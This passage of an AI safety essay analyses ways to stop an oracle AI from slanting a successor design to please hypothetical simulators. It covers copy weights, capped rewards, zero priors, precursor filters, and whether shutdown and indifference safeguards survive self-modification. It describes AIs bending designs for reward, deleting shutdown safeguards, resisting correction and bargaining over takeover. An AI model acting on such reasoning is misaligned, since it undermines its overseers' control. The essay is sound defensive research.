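A realism weight applies to whole worlds, so it does not discount a copy of the oracle that runs on a computer in an ordinary universe. Designers could instead discount the copies themselves, wherever they run, by having the oracle multiply each simulated copy's reward by a factor called the copy weight. If the copy weight is 1, a copy's reward matters as much as the original's, and a simulator that runs enough episodes determines which design the oracle submits.

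The idea has four versions. The designers can make the copy weight small, or make it zero. They can leave the oracle's values alone and change its beliefs, so that it assigns zero prior probability to every world in which someone is simulating it. Or they can instruct it to act as if it were the oracle in this box, answering this question, even if it isn't. In each case, they want the oracle to submit the design that would be best if it were the original.

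### Outbidding a small weight

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces the idea of swaying an AI with simulations to Rolf Nelson, who posted it on a message board in 2007. In Nelson's scenario, a hostile AI can't tell whether it is real or in a simulation that people will shut down if it misbehaves. In a later discussion of the scenario, one participant tried giving simulated copies less weight, using invented numbers. The AI thinks it is equally likely to be real or a copy. A real AI loses 10 by giving in and gains 50 by refusing, while a copy gains 10 by giving in and loses 100 by refusing. With equal weights, giving in is worth 0 on average and refusing is worth −25, so the AI gives in. With a copy weight of 0.001, giving in is worth about −5 and refusing about 25, so it refuses.

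The discount works there because the odds of being a copy are fixed. But a simulator can change those odds by running more copies. Suppose it runs n copies of the oracle's episode, and gives a reward of 1 to copies that submit the bent design and 0 to copies that submit the honest one. The original and the copies run the same program on the same question, so they all submit the same design. With a copy weight of 0.001, the totals are

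honest: 0.8 + 0.001 × n × 0 = 0.8

bent: 0.7 + 0.001 × n × 1 = 0.7 + 0.001n

and the bent design wins once n exceeds 100. If the simulator leaves honest copies their usual 0.8, it needs more than 500. If the oracle hides the slant well enough to earn 0.79, it needs only 11 copies that punish honesty. A smaller weight just raises the price. At one billionth, the simulator needs 100 million copies, which may be cheap for an AI that has taken over a planet.

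The simulator can change the oracle's choice even if it is unlikely to exist. If the oracle thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody is running a billion copies, the expected number of copies is 1,000. At a weight of 0.001, those copies add 1 to the value of the bent design, ten times what it needs to win.

A small weight works even less well when real rewards are rare. A counterfactual oracle, which gets a reward only when an erasure hides its answer, loses just 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 in expectation by bending its answer. A simulator that stages an erasure in every copy then needs only two copies. If the company gives no reward for an answer, a single copy is enough, because there is no real reward to outweigh it. Redwood Research thinks an AI that seeks reward might similarly act as though it were still in training after its developers have stopped training it, since only in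 training would its actions earn anything.

### Capping the copies' total

Designers can stop the bidding by limiting the copies' total contribution. The oracle averages the copies' rewards instead of adding them up, then multiplies the average by a fixed cap K. The average can't exceed 1, so the copies can't add more than K, however many there are. With K at 0.05, the bent design is worth at most 0.75 and the honest one at least 0.8. In this example, any cap below 0.1 keeps the honest design ahead.

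The cap, K, has to cover all simulators jointly. If the oracle allowed 0.05 to each of three simulators that wanted the same bent design, they could add 0.15 between them. K also has to be smaller than the real reward that the oracle loses by bending the design. If a slant loses it 0.01, K must be below 0.01, or below 0.0001 for a counterfactual oracle with one erasure in a hundred. The company doesn't know in advance how well its oracle could hide a slant, so it can't be sure that any positive cap is small enough.

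The argument for giving copies zero weight is that they then drop out of the calculation, so the honest design wins by the value the slant would lose, even if the oracle is almost certain that it is a copy. This is effective disbelief applied to being simulated. But if the original ever became wrongly certain that it was a copy, it would value every design at 0 and have no reason to do its job. A small capped weight would still give it a reason.

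### Changing beliefs instead of values

A prior of zero leads to the same choice of design as a copy weight of zero, but it gives the AI a false belief, as the zero prior does in the detonator problem. If someone asks how likely it is that anyone is simulating the conversation, an oracle with a copy weight of zero can give its honest estimate, while one with a zero prior has to say this is impossible, whatever evidence it has seen.

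In the discussion of Nelson's scenario, one participant argued that a copy's reward is worth less than the original's, since winning inside a simulation while losing in the world that runs it is still losing. On this view, a faithful copy would sacrifice itself for the original. Another participant pointed out that Nelson's AI wants a particular computation completed, and a computation completed inside a simulation has been completed. An oracle's reward is more like that computation than like a paperclip. A 1 in a copy's memory is as much a 1 as the one in the company's database, so an oracle that simply values high reward isn't mistaken to value both equally. Its designers have to give it a preference for one particular reward.

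### Telling the original from its copies

To prefer the original's reward, the oracle needs a way to identify the original. Armstrong's instruction to act as the oracle in this box doesn't provide one, because a simulator can give a copy the same instruction.

The commenter who objected to Armstrong's instruction pointed out that the problem is worse for an oracle that learns from examples. A distant superintelligence could have generated all of the oracle's training data as well as its current question, so nothing the oracle has seen would let it distinguish the company's box from simulated ones.

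The zero prior rules out a kind of world, so it doesn't need to point at a box. The person who suggested it in that discussion conceded that it would fail against a superintelligence able to simulate the whole reachable universe, but thought it would work against most others.

But if the designers haven't built the prior in before training, they can only add a sentence about it to the question. The simulator can add the same sentence and still give its copies the highest score for the answer it wants. An oracle that obeys instructions because obedience brings reward must then weigh the company's reward against the simulator's again.

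The objection is weaker against a disposition that is really part of the oracle. A faithful copy has the disposition too, so it submits the honest design and ignores the reward it is missing. If the simulator removes the disposition, it is running a different system, whose choices are no evidence about the original's. The oracle therefore never has to find out whether it is the original or a copy. Instilling the disposition is hard, though, since the oracle's trainers can't observe the difference either.

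Ordinary training may partly teach an oracle to give simulated copies no weight, by penalising it when it gives up real reward for their sake. But if slanting an answer loses the oracle little real reward, there is again little to penalise, and the lesson may not carry over to a request that the oracle gets only once, such as designing a successor. The trainers also can't show the oracle an outside simulator's episode and teach it to ignore the reward there. They can run simulated episodes of their own, but the oracle might learn to ignore rewards only in episodes that look like the company's, and this would complicate testing.

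### Searching for the simulator

Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a mathematical way to identify simulators that does not depend on any label in the oracle's input. The AI in her scheme considers many hypotheses, each a complete candidate description of the universe. For each hypothesis, it works out which programs are running, then which of those programs are agents, how capable they are and what they want.

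Next the AI looks for its precursors, which are agents that could have followed some policy under which its program would never have run. The engineers who built the AI are precursors because they could have built something else. In a hypothesis where the AI is inside a simulation, whoever runs the simulation is also a precursor, since they could have left the computer off. If the AI finds a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, it rejects the hypothesis as a probable trap. It then works out what the human precursors in the remaining hypotheses want and acts on a combination of their wishes.

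Designers of an oracle might keep only the filter, which amounts to a zero prior on certain simulated worlds. The AI applies the filter by examining what each world contains, so it doesn't matter that a copy and the original see the same question.

The definition has gaps, some of which Kosoy points out. If a hypothesis makes it certain that H creates the AI, supposing that H did otherwise contradicts the hypothesis, and the test breaks down. Kosoy suggests also testing vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave H's choice open. She has no concrete plan for separating dangerous precursors from harmless ones, and expects this to require knowledge from outside computer science. Once her AI is confident that it has identified its precursors correctly, it defers to its users only as far as its calculation of their wishes requires.

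For an oracle that designs its successor, it matters more that the test can't detect an agent whose existence depends on the AI's own policy, as Kosoy notes. The bent successor is such an agent, because it exists only if the oracle submits the bent design. If the successor later runs copies of the oracle's episode and rewards them for bending, the filter seems to miss it. The filter also counts humans as harmless, so it would keep a hypothesis in which people run the simulation, whatever their purpose.

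Kosoy hopes a theorem might make the filter unnecessary. She conjectures that an AI and its user will reach compatible beliefs if they share a universe, start from similar assumptions and can each see what the other sees. A simulation good enough to fool the AI indefinitely would have to contain a detailed simulation of the user, who would have as much reason as the AI to believe in it. A simulator could not take the user's place, because the AI would accept only worlds that the user should also accept. Kosoy acknowledges that the argument might fail if a simulation contained only a rough sketch of the user, and that it would be circular if the theorem held only when the AI and the user already want similar things.

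All of this assumes an AI that handles explicit hypotheses with an algorithm proven, or at least conjectured, to converge on the right one. When asked about an AI that updated its beliefs by complicated rules of thumb, in which something harmful might hide outside any hypothesis, Kosoy replied that her AI would not work that way. Today's trained models have no such guarantee, so their developers have no list of hypotheses to filter.

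### Whether an AI would listen to simulators

These precautions may be unnecessary if a capable AI would ignore simulators anyway. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it mostly would. They are mainly responding to people who hope to keep an AI well behaved by moving it through ever larger simulations, so that it is never sure it has reached the real world. They think it would recognize the real world, because that is the first place large enough to explain how the AI came to exist and has far more computing power than the AI needs to run. If the AI makes a brilliant stock trade, a billion human-level trades may follow in response, and its makers couldn't plausibly fake those.

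They concede that an AI might worry a little about more advanced simulators beyond the universe it can see. But it would have no particular reason to think that these simulators cared how it treated people, and some other being might just as easily be upset if the AI left people alive. The AI would weigh these remote possibilities against the resources that people control on its home planet, which would be very useful to it early on.

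Matolcsi thinks the AI would have a good idea of what its simulators want. He proposes that, if people build an AI that shares their aims and then settle much of the universe, they should simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. When a simulated AI takes over but leaves people alive and free on Earth, the simulators would reward it with ten real planets. A hostile AI in the real world would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, sparing Earth loses it one planet if it is real and gains it ten if it is simulated, so sparing Earth is the better choice if the chance that it is simulated is above one in eleven. Matolcsi also requires the AI to commit itself before it becomes clever enough to test whether its world is real.

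In a reply under Matolcsi's essay, Soares argued that the simulations and their number make no difference to this argument. An AI that wants paperclips compares the total it can expect under each policy, so a million copies that each earn ten planets are worth the same to it as one copy that earns ten million. The argument depends instead on whether the people who survive can offer the AI enough, and he doubts that they can. If humanity's success was as unlikely as 75 coin tosses all coming up heads at the point where the branches of the quantum multiverse split, the surviving branches would struggle to buy the others even one star with everything they owned. They would also be bidding against every other being that wanted something from the same AI.

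Matolcsi thought success was far more likely than that, and he and Soares argued at length about how much a few quantum events could change over years or decades. Matolcsi agreed that the number of simulations wouldn't matter to an ideal reasoner, but he thinks there is a decent chance that the first AI to take over will reason less ideally, perhaps by causal decision theory. Running many copies would also take few resources compared with those given in the trade.

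Most of Soares's objections don't carry over to an oracle that cares only about its reward. That reward can't exceed 1, so a simulator can improve its offer only by running more copies. The number of copies therefore matters here, even to an ideal reasoner. The simulator also gives up far less than the humans in Matolcsi's scenario, who have to give away planets, because it can reward a copy of the oracle by changing a number in its own computer. And an oracle that only answers a question can't use a stock market to test whether its world is real.

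The worry about competing bids still applies. If n copies reward the bent design and m reward the honest one, then at a copy weight of 0.001 the oracle bends only if n exceeds m by more than 100. Simulators with conflicting aims could cancel each other out, and the company could try to counter a hostile simulator by running its own copies that reward the honest design. But one commenter on Matolcsi's essay pointed out that an AI that has already taken over could run simulations too, and could devote far more resources to them than people could. The company would probably lose to such an AI, and a cap or a weight of zero removes the need to compete.

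Others doubted that anyone would keep such promises. People who had come safely through the arrival of advanced AI would no longer need to keep them, and one commenter compared Matolcsi's commitment to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi answered that an adult would usually keep a vow to spend one hundred-millionth of it that way. A bent successor would also be tempted not to reward the copies, since it would already exist and could gain nothing more by doing so. If the oracle thought the copies had only an even chance of being rewarded, and would otherwise all get nothing, the simulator would need more than 200 copies instead of 100, a small difference for a successor with a planet's worth of computers.

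Matolcsi expects his offer to work best on an AI that cares only about its own survival, its reward signal or some limited task. Such an AI gains little from one more planet, and it badly wants to avoid being switched off if it is in a simulation. He suggests asking it to do more than spare people. It would build a successor that shares human aims and protects the old AI, then hand over power to that successor. In return, the simulators would guarantee its survival. An AI that merely spared people would survive with a probability of 50 per cent, and one that harmed them needlessly with at most 25 per cent. This is the oracle's problem with the roles reversed, because people are the simulators and the AI slants its successor in their favour. A hostile simulator could make the same offer to an oracle in return for a design that favours the simulator.

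If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a copy weight of zero gives the company little extra protection against an AI that wants things in the wider world. Matolcsi's argument implies that the zero weight matters a great deal for an oracle, which is unusually easy to sway because it cares only about its own reward. Both views can be true, because they mostly describe different kinds of AI.

Matolcsi thinks a zero weight also has a drawback. If an AI with this barrier escaped its makers' control, it would not care what happened to it in a simulation, so people could no longer use his offer to persuade it to spare them.

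## Whether the barriers last when the AI reflects or designs a successor

An AI that escaped its makers' control would keep ignoring simulators only as long as its barrier worked. It could lose the barrier by rewriting its own code or by handing its work to a successor that lacks one, or it could learn something that makes the barrier useless. A barrier that survives one of these changes may not survive another.

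### Whether the AI would remove its own barrier

An AI that can rewrite itself has to judge each change by its current values. Soares and colleagues set out the usual conclusion that an AI with utility function U normally achieves more of U by continuing to pursue it. The AI therefore has a reason to keep U, even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. In their models, every action also selects the policy or utility function that the AI will have at the next step. For example, an AI playing chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it type a command to set its utility to 1 permanently. If it scores the future with the utility function it will have after the command, it can't do better than type it. If it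 uses its present utility function, the command only makes it stop trying to win. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the AI foresees the effects of each change and judges them by its current utility function.

A barrier inside the AI's utility function tends to last, but the AI may remove a barrier placed elsewhere in its code. Arbital's article on utility indifference describes a paperclip-making AI whose programmers have added a function that suspends it when someone presses a button. The rest of the code still searches for ways to make paperclips, including deleting that function.

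The baseline barrier is part of the utility function, and the two AIs that Armstrong used to introduce it can also be used to check whether it lasts. Clippy has the corrected utility p′, which is the number of paperclips minus the number expected if Clippy had never started. If it switched back to plain p, it would cooperate with Stapley and make only staples, and Stapley would make ten paperclips in return. But Stapley would also have made those ten if Clippy had never started, so the switch is worth 10 − 10 = 0 under p′. If Clippy keeps p′, it makes one paperclip, worth about 1, so it keeps the barrier. A Clippy that began with plain p would compare ten paperclips with one and refuse to install the barrier, so its makers have to build it in from the start.

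Three of the other designs give a similar result, though sometimes by a small margin. A counterfactual oracle with one erasure in a hundred would bend its successor's design if it began to value rewards for answers that people read, but it would lose only 0.001 by its present values. An oracle with a copy weight of zero, or one that values a described button, would lose the whole 0.1 if it began to care about simulated rewards and bent its design for them. With a realism weight of 0.01 and a 0.9 probability of being a copy, the loss is again 0.001, because honesty is worth 0.08 and bending is worth 0.079.

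The counterfactual oracle keeps its barrier only while it might still earn a reward. Once it learns that people will read its answer, its reward is 0 whatever it does, and it loses nothing by rewriting itself. That is another reason to shut it down before anyone reads the answer.

The argument can fail if another agent can inspect the AI's code and reward it for removing the barrier. Suppose Stapley is nearby and delivers ten paperclips only if Clippy has switched back to p. If Clippy had never started, there would be no delivery, so the corrected utility function p′ values the switch at 10 and keeping the barrier at 1, and Clippy removes the barrier. Everitt and colleagues' result doesn't cover this case, because they assume that what an AI observes can't depend on how it has modified itself. A simulator can't get an oracle to remove a zero copy weight in this way, because simulated rewards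 are worth nothing to the oracle, but anyone who controls the real reward could.

### Why indifference is weaker than wanting the barrier

In 2010, Armstrong considered whether utility indifference would survive an AI redesigning its own utility function. His correction, which he calls a filter, turns a utility function u into a function v that gives both outcomes of a chosen event the same average utility. Applying the filter to v changes nothing, and any utility function that the filter leaves unchanged is indifferent to the event. Programmers could therefore check a rewritten utility function by applying the filter and seeing whether the function changes, without understanding the rest of it. With a cruder version of the function that people can read, they could also compare the average utility of any group of worlds under each outcome.

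Armstrong thinks it "feels evident" that an AI would replace one indifferent utility function with another, unless it had a separate reason not to, such as an agent that swears to blow up AIs with such utility functions. But he warns that this isn't automatically true. The AI might also keep the filter but defeat its purpose, for example by raising the value of betrayal in worlds where the event never happens. An oracle could pass every check on its reward record while coming to value some other kind of reward more.

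Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, show how an indifferent AI can fail to preserve a safeguard. Their AI pursues an ordinary goal until someone presses a shutdown button, then follows a second utility function that rewards shutting down safely. They want it to obey the button, do nothing to cause or prevent a press, build only agents that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. To make the AI indifferent to a press, they add a correction to its utility in worlds where someone presses the button. The correction is the ordinary utility the AI would expect without a press, minus the shutdown utility it expects after one.

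They then imagine this AI writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could include a feature that safely halts the machines whenever someone presses the button. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing this feature lowers ordinary utility by 1 unit and that omitting it makes a shutdown 1,000 units worse. If the AI omits it, the correction subtracts 1,000 less, which cancels the harm, and adds 1 more for the effort saved. The AI therefore gains 1 unit even in the worlds where someone presses the button and the machines keep moving. By their proof, it would make this choice however small the gain and however great the harm.

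The AI behaves this way because, before any press, it plans exactly as if nobody will ever press the button. It won't sabotage the safeguard for its own sake, but it also won't give anything up to keep it. *Model-based Utility Functions*, a 2011 paper that also concludes that an AI won't choose to change its utility function, considers an AI that modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases value. Such an AI would leave a worthless safeguard alone until removing it brought some benefit, even just a little computing time.

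Oracles have more protection than the machinery does, because the correction for payments affects which design the oracle submits. If the oracle went back to its uncorrected utility, it would submit the bent design, which the corrected utility values at 0.7, compared with 0.8 for the other design. It would therefore give up as much as 0.1 in utility to keep the correction. If it can hide the slant so well that both designs earn 0.8, it loses this protection, and even a tiny saving is reason enough to delete the correction.

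Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same weakness in a corrective reward meant to move an AI smoothly from one goal to another: the AI would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full amount, which should make the correction more stable. For the oracle, this would mean letting it keep a small fraction f of each payment. A bent design that is certain to bring a payment would be worth 0.7 + f, so f would have to stay below 0.1, or below 0.01 if the oracle loses only 0.01 by slanting the design. An oracle that could hide the slant completely would bend the design for any f above zero.

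Arbital's article describes another difficulty, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. The size of the correction depends on estimates that change as the AI acts and learns. If the AI recalculates the correction at each step, it will disapprove of its future selves for using a different value. If the programmers write the future recalculations into the utility function, the AI stops caring about anything that matters only after the button is pressed, as with the machinery. Soares and colleagues say that another version of indifference, by Armstrong, avoids the machinery problem, but that the AI still acts as if it had false beliefs and so takes bad gambles.

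### Whether the successor gets the barrier

An oracle that values a single episode has no goals to protect after its reward, so goal preservation gives it no reason to care what its successor values. It will put a barrier in its successor only if the company's scoring rewards doing so. If the checks don't cover the barrier, and leaving it out simplifies the design enough to raise the score from 0.80 to 0.81, the oracle will leave it out. This is true of all five designs.

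An oracle that values later events is more dangerous. If it wants a particular button pressed, at any time, it can best protect that goal by bending the design so that its successor also wants the button pressed and will press it. The company wants the oracle to pass on its barrier without the objective that contains it, but the goal-preservation argument gives no reason to expect the oracle to pass on one without the other.

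An AI with broader goals, such as Clippy, would pass its barrier on to a successor, but perhaps not in the form its designers expected. Clippy's baseline is a world where Clippy never started. If the successor's baseline were instead a world where the successor never started, the successor would ignore any benefit that depended only on Clippy having run. Clippy counts such benefits in full, so it would give the successor its own baseline. Designers who use a zero copy weight also have to specify whether the successor should ignore copies of the oracle or copies of itself.

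The company could take away reward for any design without a barrier. Soares and colleagues distrust such penalties, including one for building agents that lack shutdown buttons, because an AI that still gains from the forbidden result will search for a way to get it that the definition misses. They think running that search is a mistake even if it is expected to fail, and compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. Their objection is weaker if the oracle omits the barrier only to save effort, since a penalty that outweighs the effort saved then removes the motive, but it applies in full if a trading partner offers the oracle something in return for the omission.

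Telling the AI to preserve the safeguard no matter what has the opposite problem. Soares and colleagues expect that it would use significant resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They leave open how much effort an AI should be willing to put into this, and see a tension between passing on the safeguard and pursuing the ordinary goal without distraction.

### Barriers in the decision rule

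Armstrong expects an AI that follows anti-functional decision theory, the default-answer rule, to leave the rule out of any successor it designs, so designers would always have to make sure the rule is still there.

The rule is unstable because the AI still values what it refuses to trade for. Suppose Clippy has plain p and causal decision theory, and Stapley will read Clippy's code tomorrow before choosing what to make. If Clippy leaves its code alone, Stapley will see that Clippy is going to defect, and Clippy will get only the one paperclip it makes itself. If Clippy rewrites itself today as an agent that keeps such deals, it will get ten. The rewriting causes the gain, so even an AI that considers only the effects of its actions has a reason to do it. The case for rewriting is weaker with partners that made their predictions before the change or will never see the code, since rewriting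 has no effect on them.

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes what a lasting barrier of this kind would need. Besides defecting against its own copies and cheating on acausal deals, an agent with what the essay calls a "dumb decision theory" would

- be unable to commit itself in advance;
- never doubt which agent it is;
- never pay in a counterfactual mugging;
- never turn itself into an agent without these properties, or build one.

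The essay illustrates the mugging with two buttons. An AI can press one that ends the episode and gives it a reward of 1, or another that lowers its own reward by 1 and gives its predecessor 10. If the AI already exists, it seems to have no reason to press the second button. But its predecessor might be simulating it to decide whether to let it exist, in which case pressing that button improves its chances. A successor deciding whether to reward the oracle that designed it faces much the same choice.

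An agent with causal decision theory would defect, cheat and refuse to pay, and might never doubt which agent it is. But causal decision theory does worse than its rivals on many problems, which gives the agent a reason to abandon it. One commenter thought the usual reward-based training already pushes a reward-seeking AI towards most of the list, although selecting among whole models instead of single actions might encourage collusion. They also thought the ban on self-modification would be hard to guarantee, because an AI that reasoned for long enough would probably come to act on its long-term values. Another commenter expected that building such an agent would be about as hard as aligning one with human values.

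One reply to the worry that these agents have to be kept stupid is that a dumb agent might think that agents that trade are giving up utility for no reason. This isn't quite right for a causal agent that values p, since the trades would bring it more paperclips. It is right if the agent values p′ instead and the partner is distant. The agent then refuses the trade because it doesn't want what the partner offers, so no ban is needed to stop it from changing its mind.

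### When the AI learns new physics

The realism weight is the barrier most exposed to scientific discovery, because it depends on known physics. It could go wrong if, for example, the designers set the weight at 1 for universes that obey the laws known today and 0.01 for all others, and the oracle then finds strong evidence of a new law. Suppose the oracle thinks there is a 98 per cent chance that the law is real and that it is the original oracle. It thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that it is a copy in a universe that obeys the old laws, where a simulator is feeding it false data.

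The weight reduces the 98 per cent to 0.0098 and leaves the 2 per cent at 0.02. The oracle then chooses as if it were about 67 per cent likely to be a copy, and it changes its design to suit a simulator that would reward it. Without any barrier it would have used the true figure of 2 per cent and stayed honest, so the barrier causes the problem it was meant to prevent.

Armstrong's condition is that the universe should *roughly* follow known physics, which would accommodate many discoveries, especially ones that matter only in extreme conditions. A definition based on the oracle's best current theory would adapt to larger changes, but a simulator that supplied the evidence could then shape the definition. The company could also correct the weight by hand after a discovery. But the correction is a loss by the AI's present values, so an AI that cares about what happens afterwards has a reason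 to resist it and keep the mistake.

A described button depends less on fundamental physics, because a new theory of particles wouldn't change what counts as a button. The other designs don't mention physical laws, but new physics could still weaken the baseline barrier if it implied that a partner thought to be out of reach can see whether the AI started.

### When the AI concludes that it is probably simulated

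An AI may also learn, perhaps correctly, that simulations of episodes like its own are common. This can change its behaviour without changing its values. In one example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing a button gives an AI 1 point now and takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An AI that cares only about the present step presses the button, but it stops once it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is already past step 1,000.

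The baseline barrier and the counterfactual oracle hold only while the oracle thinks simulations are rare enough, because a simulator can stage the start-up or the erasure. The oracle may stop thinking so as it learns. Utility indifference fails if the oracle becomes certain of being rewarded, because its calculation then requires dividing zero by zero. Armstrong worried about letting the AI sort the worlds itself partly because it would be improving its view of the world at the same time.

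A zero copy weight holds up much better. If the oracle puts the probability of being a copy at s, the honest design still has an advantage of 0.1 × (1 − s), whatever the simulators promise. But when s is 99.999 per cent, that advantage is only one millionth. If the oracle also cares slightly about something a copy can achieve just as well, such as finishing quickly, that preference could decide which design it submits. The described button is equally strong and has the same thin margin. A fixed realism weight fails once the oracle learns of enough copies.

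Another approach is to limit how the AI uses its beliefs. *Open Problems with Myopia* mentions a proposal by Cohen and colleagues for an AI that plans with only its most probable model of the world, which might leave it with no doubt about where it is. A commenter objected that this helps only if the AI thinks it probably isn't in a simulation. An AI that put the probability of being in a simulation at 45 per cent would ignore simulators completely, but at 55 per cent it would obey them completely if a single simulated world became its most probable model.

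The same commenter found a flaw in the wish that an AI should always think it knows who it is, since an AI could be quite sure that it is in a simulation. Designers need the AI to believe that it is on an original planet where life arose naturally, and that humans made it without any other intelligence having created or arranged those humans. The commenter thought this belief was too specific for developers to instil with their present control over what AIs believe. Training may not help much either. The commenter who was hopeful about most of the list was less hopeful about simulators, guessing that they would usually reward the same behaviour as training does, so training would rarely penalise an AI for trying to please them.

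## What an oracle with a barrier can still be used for

Even a lasting barrier is of little use to the company if the oracle can no longer supply a good successor. Holtman observed that it is easy to make an AI indifferent but hard to keep it useful, and he gives a general method for creating indifference. Designers draw a diagram with arrows that lead from the AI's action, through everything the action affects, to the AI's reward. To make the AI indifferent to one item in the diagram, they find every route to the reward that passes through that item, then delete or redirect arrows until no such route remains.

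Two of these routes run through the successor, which can reward the oracle for a distorted design or earn it an honest score by doing well in the company's trial. If the designers cut every route through the successor, they remove both the reward for distortion and the trial. The oracle's reward must then come from something that a person or a program can judge without running the successor. Utility indifference can keep the trial, but only if the designers define in advance which of the successor's effects count as rewarding a distorted design.

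### Scoring an answer that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle gets a reward only when an erasure hides its answer, so the company gives up some answers and most of its feedback. If it asks 10,000 questions and erases one answer in a hundred, it can expect about 100 scored episodes, usually between 80 and 120. People read the other 9,900 answers, but the oracle learns nothing from them. Staff who find a mistake in one of those answers can't use it to correct the oracle, because a reward that depends on people having read the answer would give the oracle a reason to influence them. *Problems with counterfactual oracles* describes this as a split between "training" episodes and "use" episodes.

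A hundred scored answers may not teach an oracle much. Armstrong and O'Rourke's small network had only 26 company profits to learn, and their graph shows its progress every 500 erased episodes. At an erasure rate of 0.01, each interval would take 50,000 questions. The company can put many questions into one episode and add up the scores, but this doesn't increase the expected number of scored answers. If it asks its 10,000 questions in 100 batches of 100, it still expects 100 scored answers, but has a 37 per cent chance of getting none.

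The quality of the answers people read depends on how well the program scores the hidden ones, so the program also needs something to compare a hidden answer with. A forecast of a share price in three months is easy to score, because the program can look up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a harder example, in which people ask whether a medical treatment will work. They get useful answers only if they test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs and then let the program use the result.

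No later event shows which design for a successor was right. Heitzig points out that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them, and a design is the extreme case, since it is useless until someone acts on it. The program could check that the design's code runs and that any proofs in it are valid, but the oracle would then aim to pass those checks, whatever else the design did. The program can't test the successor by running it, because the successor could then reward the oracle.

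The company could ask the oracle to forecast how each of, say, 50 designs written by its own engineers would score in a trial. When an erasure hides a forecast, the company builds that design and the program compares its score with the forecast. This happens for only one forecast in a hundred on average, so the company can ask about many designs and build very few.

The forecast barely affects the trial, so a prediction for a world where nobody reads it still gives the company the number it wants. But the trial runs a candidate in a world where the oracle's reward counts. If a hostile candidate could reach the scoring program, it might reward the oracle for overrating it, because that policy would lead people to build the candidate in the other 99 cases. The company would have to seal the trial off from the scoring program.

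*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* suggests another route, supervised learning, in which a system trains on questions paired with correct answers, called labels. The oracle's own answer must not influence the labels, but people may look at the question when they produce them. The company's engineers could therefore write their own design whenever an erasure occurs, and the program could score the hidden design by how close it comes to theirs. In a version that Christiano calls counterfactual oversight, the system predicts what a person would have told it to do.

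This makes a design request scorable, but the oracle now earns the most reward by imitating the engineers. If it knew of a much better design, it would lose reward by submitting it. The company gets designs about as good as its own staff would write, but faster. *Counterfactual Oracles* also warns that a system that can't predict people exactly might instead predict something that resembles a person but has other values.

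Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle, which picks from a short list, suits questions that no later fact settles. For example, to find out which research project is most likely to succeed, they suggest funding the oracle's choice along with a random project from the list, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does than the random one, even if people judge this subjectively. The company could compare two candidate successors in the same way. The oracle couldn't write a promise to favor it into a successor's design, because people would have written all the designs. But it could choose the candidate most likely to favor it in return, and that candidate would be running before the company entered the reward.

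### A predictor that learns from fixed records

Erasures may be unnecessary if an AI never learns from the effects of its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes a system, the Predictor, that estimates how likely statements are to be true. It learns from a fixed set of records, and what happens after people read its answers affects neither its training nor the choice between saved versions of it. Developers may add those events to the records for a later Predictor. A company could read all 10,000 answers because none would be erased.

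A design would have to come from separate code that people can inspect. For each design it proposes, this code could query the Predictor for the probability of a particular harm, and the system would withhold any design whose risk was too high. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with a similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that both are small, because the harms they consider require either many coordinated errors or very large ones.

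One modest error could be enough for a bent design, if the Predictor rated it slightly safer than it was. The argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the data to mislead the Predictor, so it doesn't cover a simulator that supplies a copy's entire training set. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for preparing the records but not a finished method, and they leave the case of several interacting Predictors, which also causes trouble for counterfactual oracles, to future work.

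### Estimating a world without the AI

The baseline barrier adds little difficulty if the oracle values only the number that the company enters, because the baseline is then 0. It is harder to apply when the oracle values something that others also produce. For example, if the company judges a successor by its profits over two years, the oracle must estimate, for each design it considers, what the profits would have been if it had never started. Nobody will ever observe those profits.

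An error in the baseline can make a trade worthwhile again if it differs between designs, whereas an error shared by every design lowers all their scores equally. Suppose a distant partner adds 0.3 to the value of the bent design, and a separately trained component estimates the baseline but detects only 60 per cent of that added value. After the subtraction, 0.12 remains, so the bent design is worth 0.82 and beats the honest one. If the slant lowers the oracle's score by only 0.01, the component must detect all but about 3 per cent of the added value to block the trade. These errors cancel if a single model estimates both the total and the baseline, which is a reason not to build the two separately.

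Holtman's own version of the counterfactual oracle has a similar problem. It plans for an imagined world where people always see a blank screen, so the company loses no answers. But its learning system has to predict how people react to a blank screen, and real people never see one. Holtman suggests using records of times when people got an answer to a different question, since that told them as little about this question as a blank screen would. He regards Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures as a form of exploration that supplies the missing cases.

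The company could do something similar for the baseline by leaving the oracle switched off on random days to see how an ordinary day goes without it. This would be little help in predicting two years without the successor, because the company builds the successor only once and has no comparable period to learn from.

### Conditions that reach beyond the episode

Armstrong wrote his physical conditions for an AI that values human flourishing, and one of them concerns how the universe will fare over trillions of years. But an oracle is supposed to care only about a single episode. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this restriction crucial for their low-bandwidth design, because an oracle that cared about later events could give a series of answers that were each safe alone but dangerous together.

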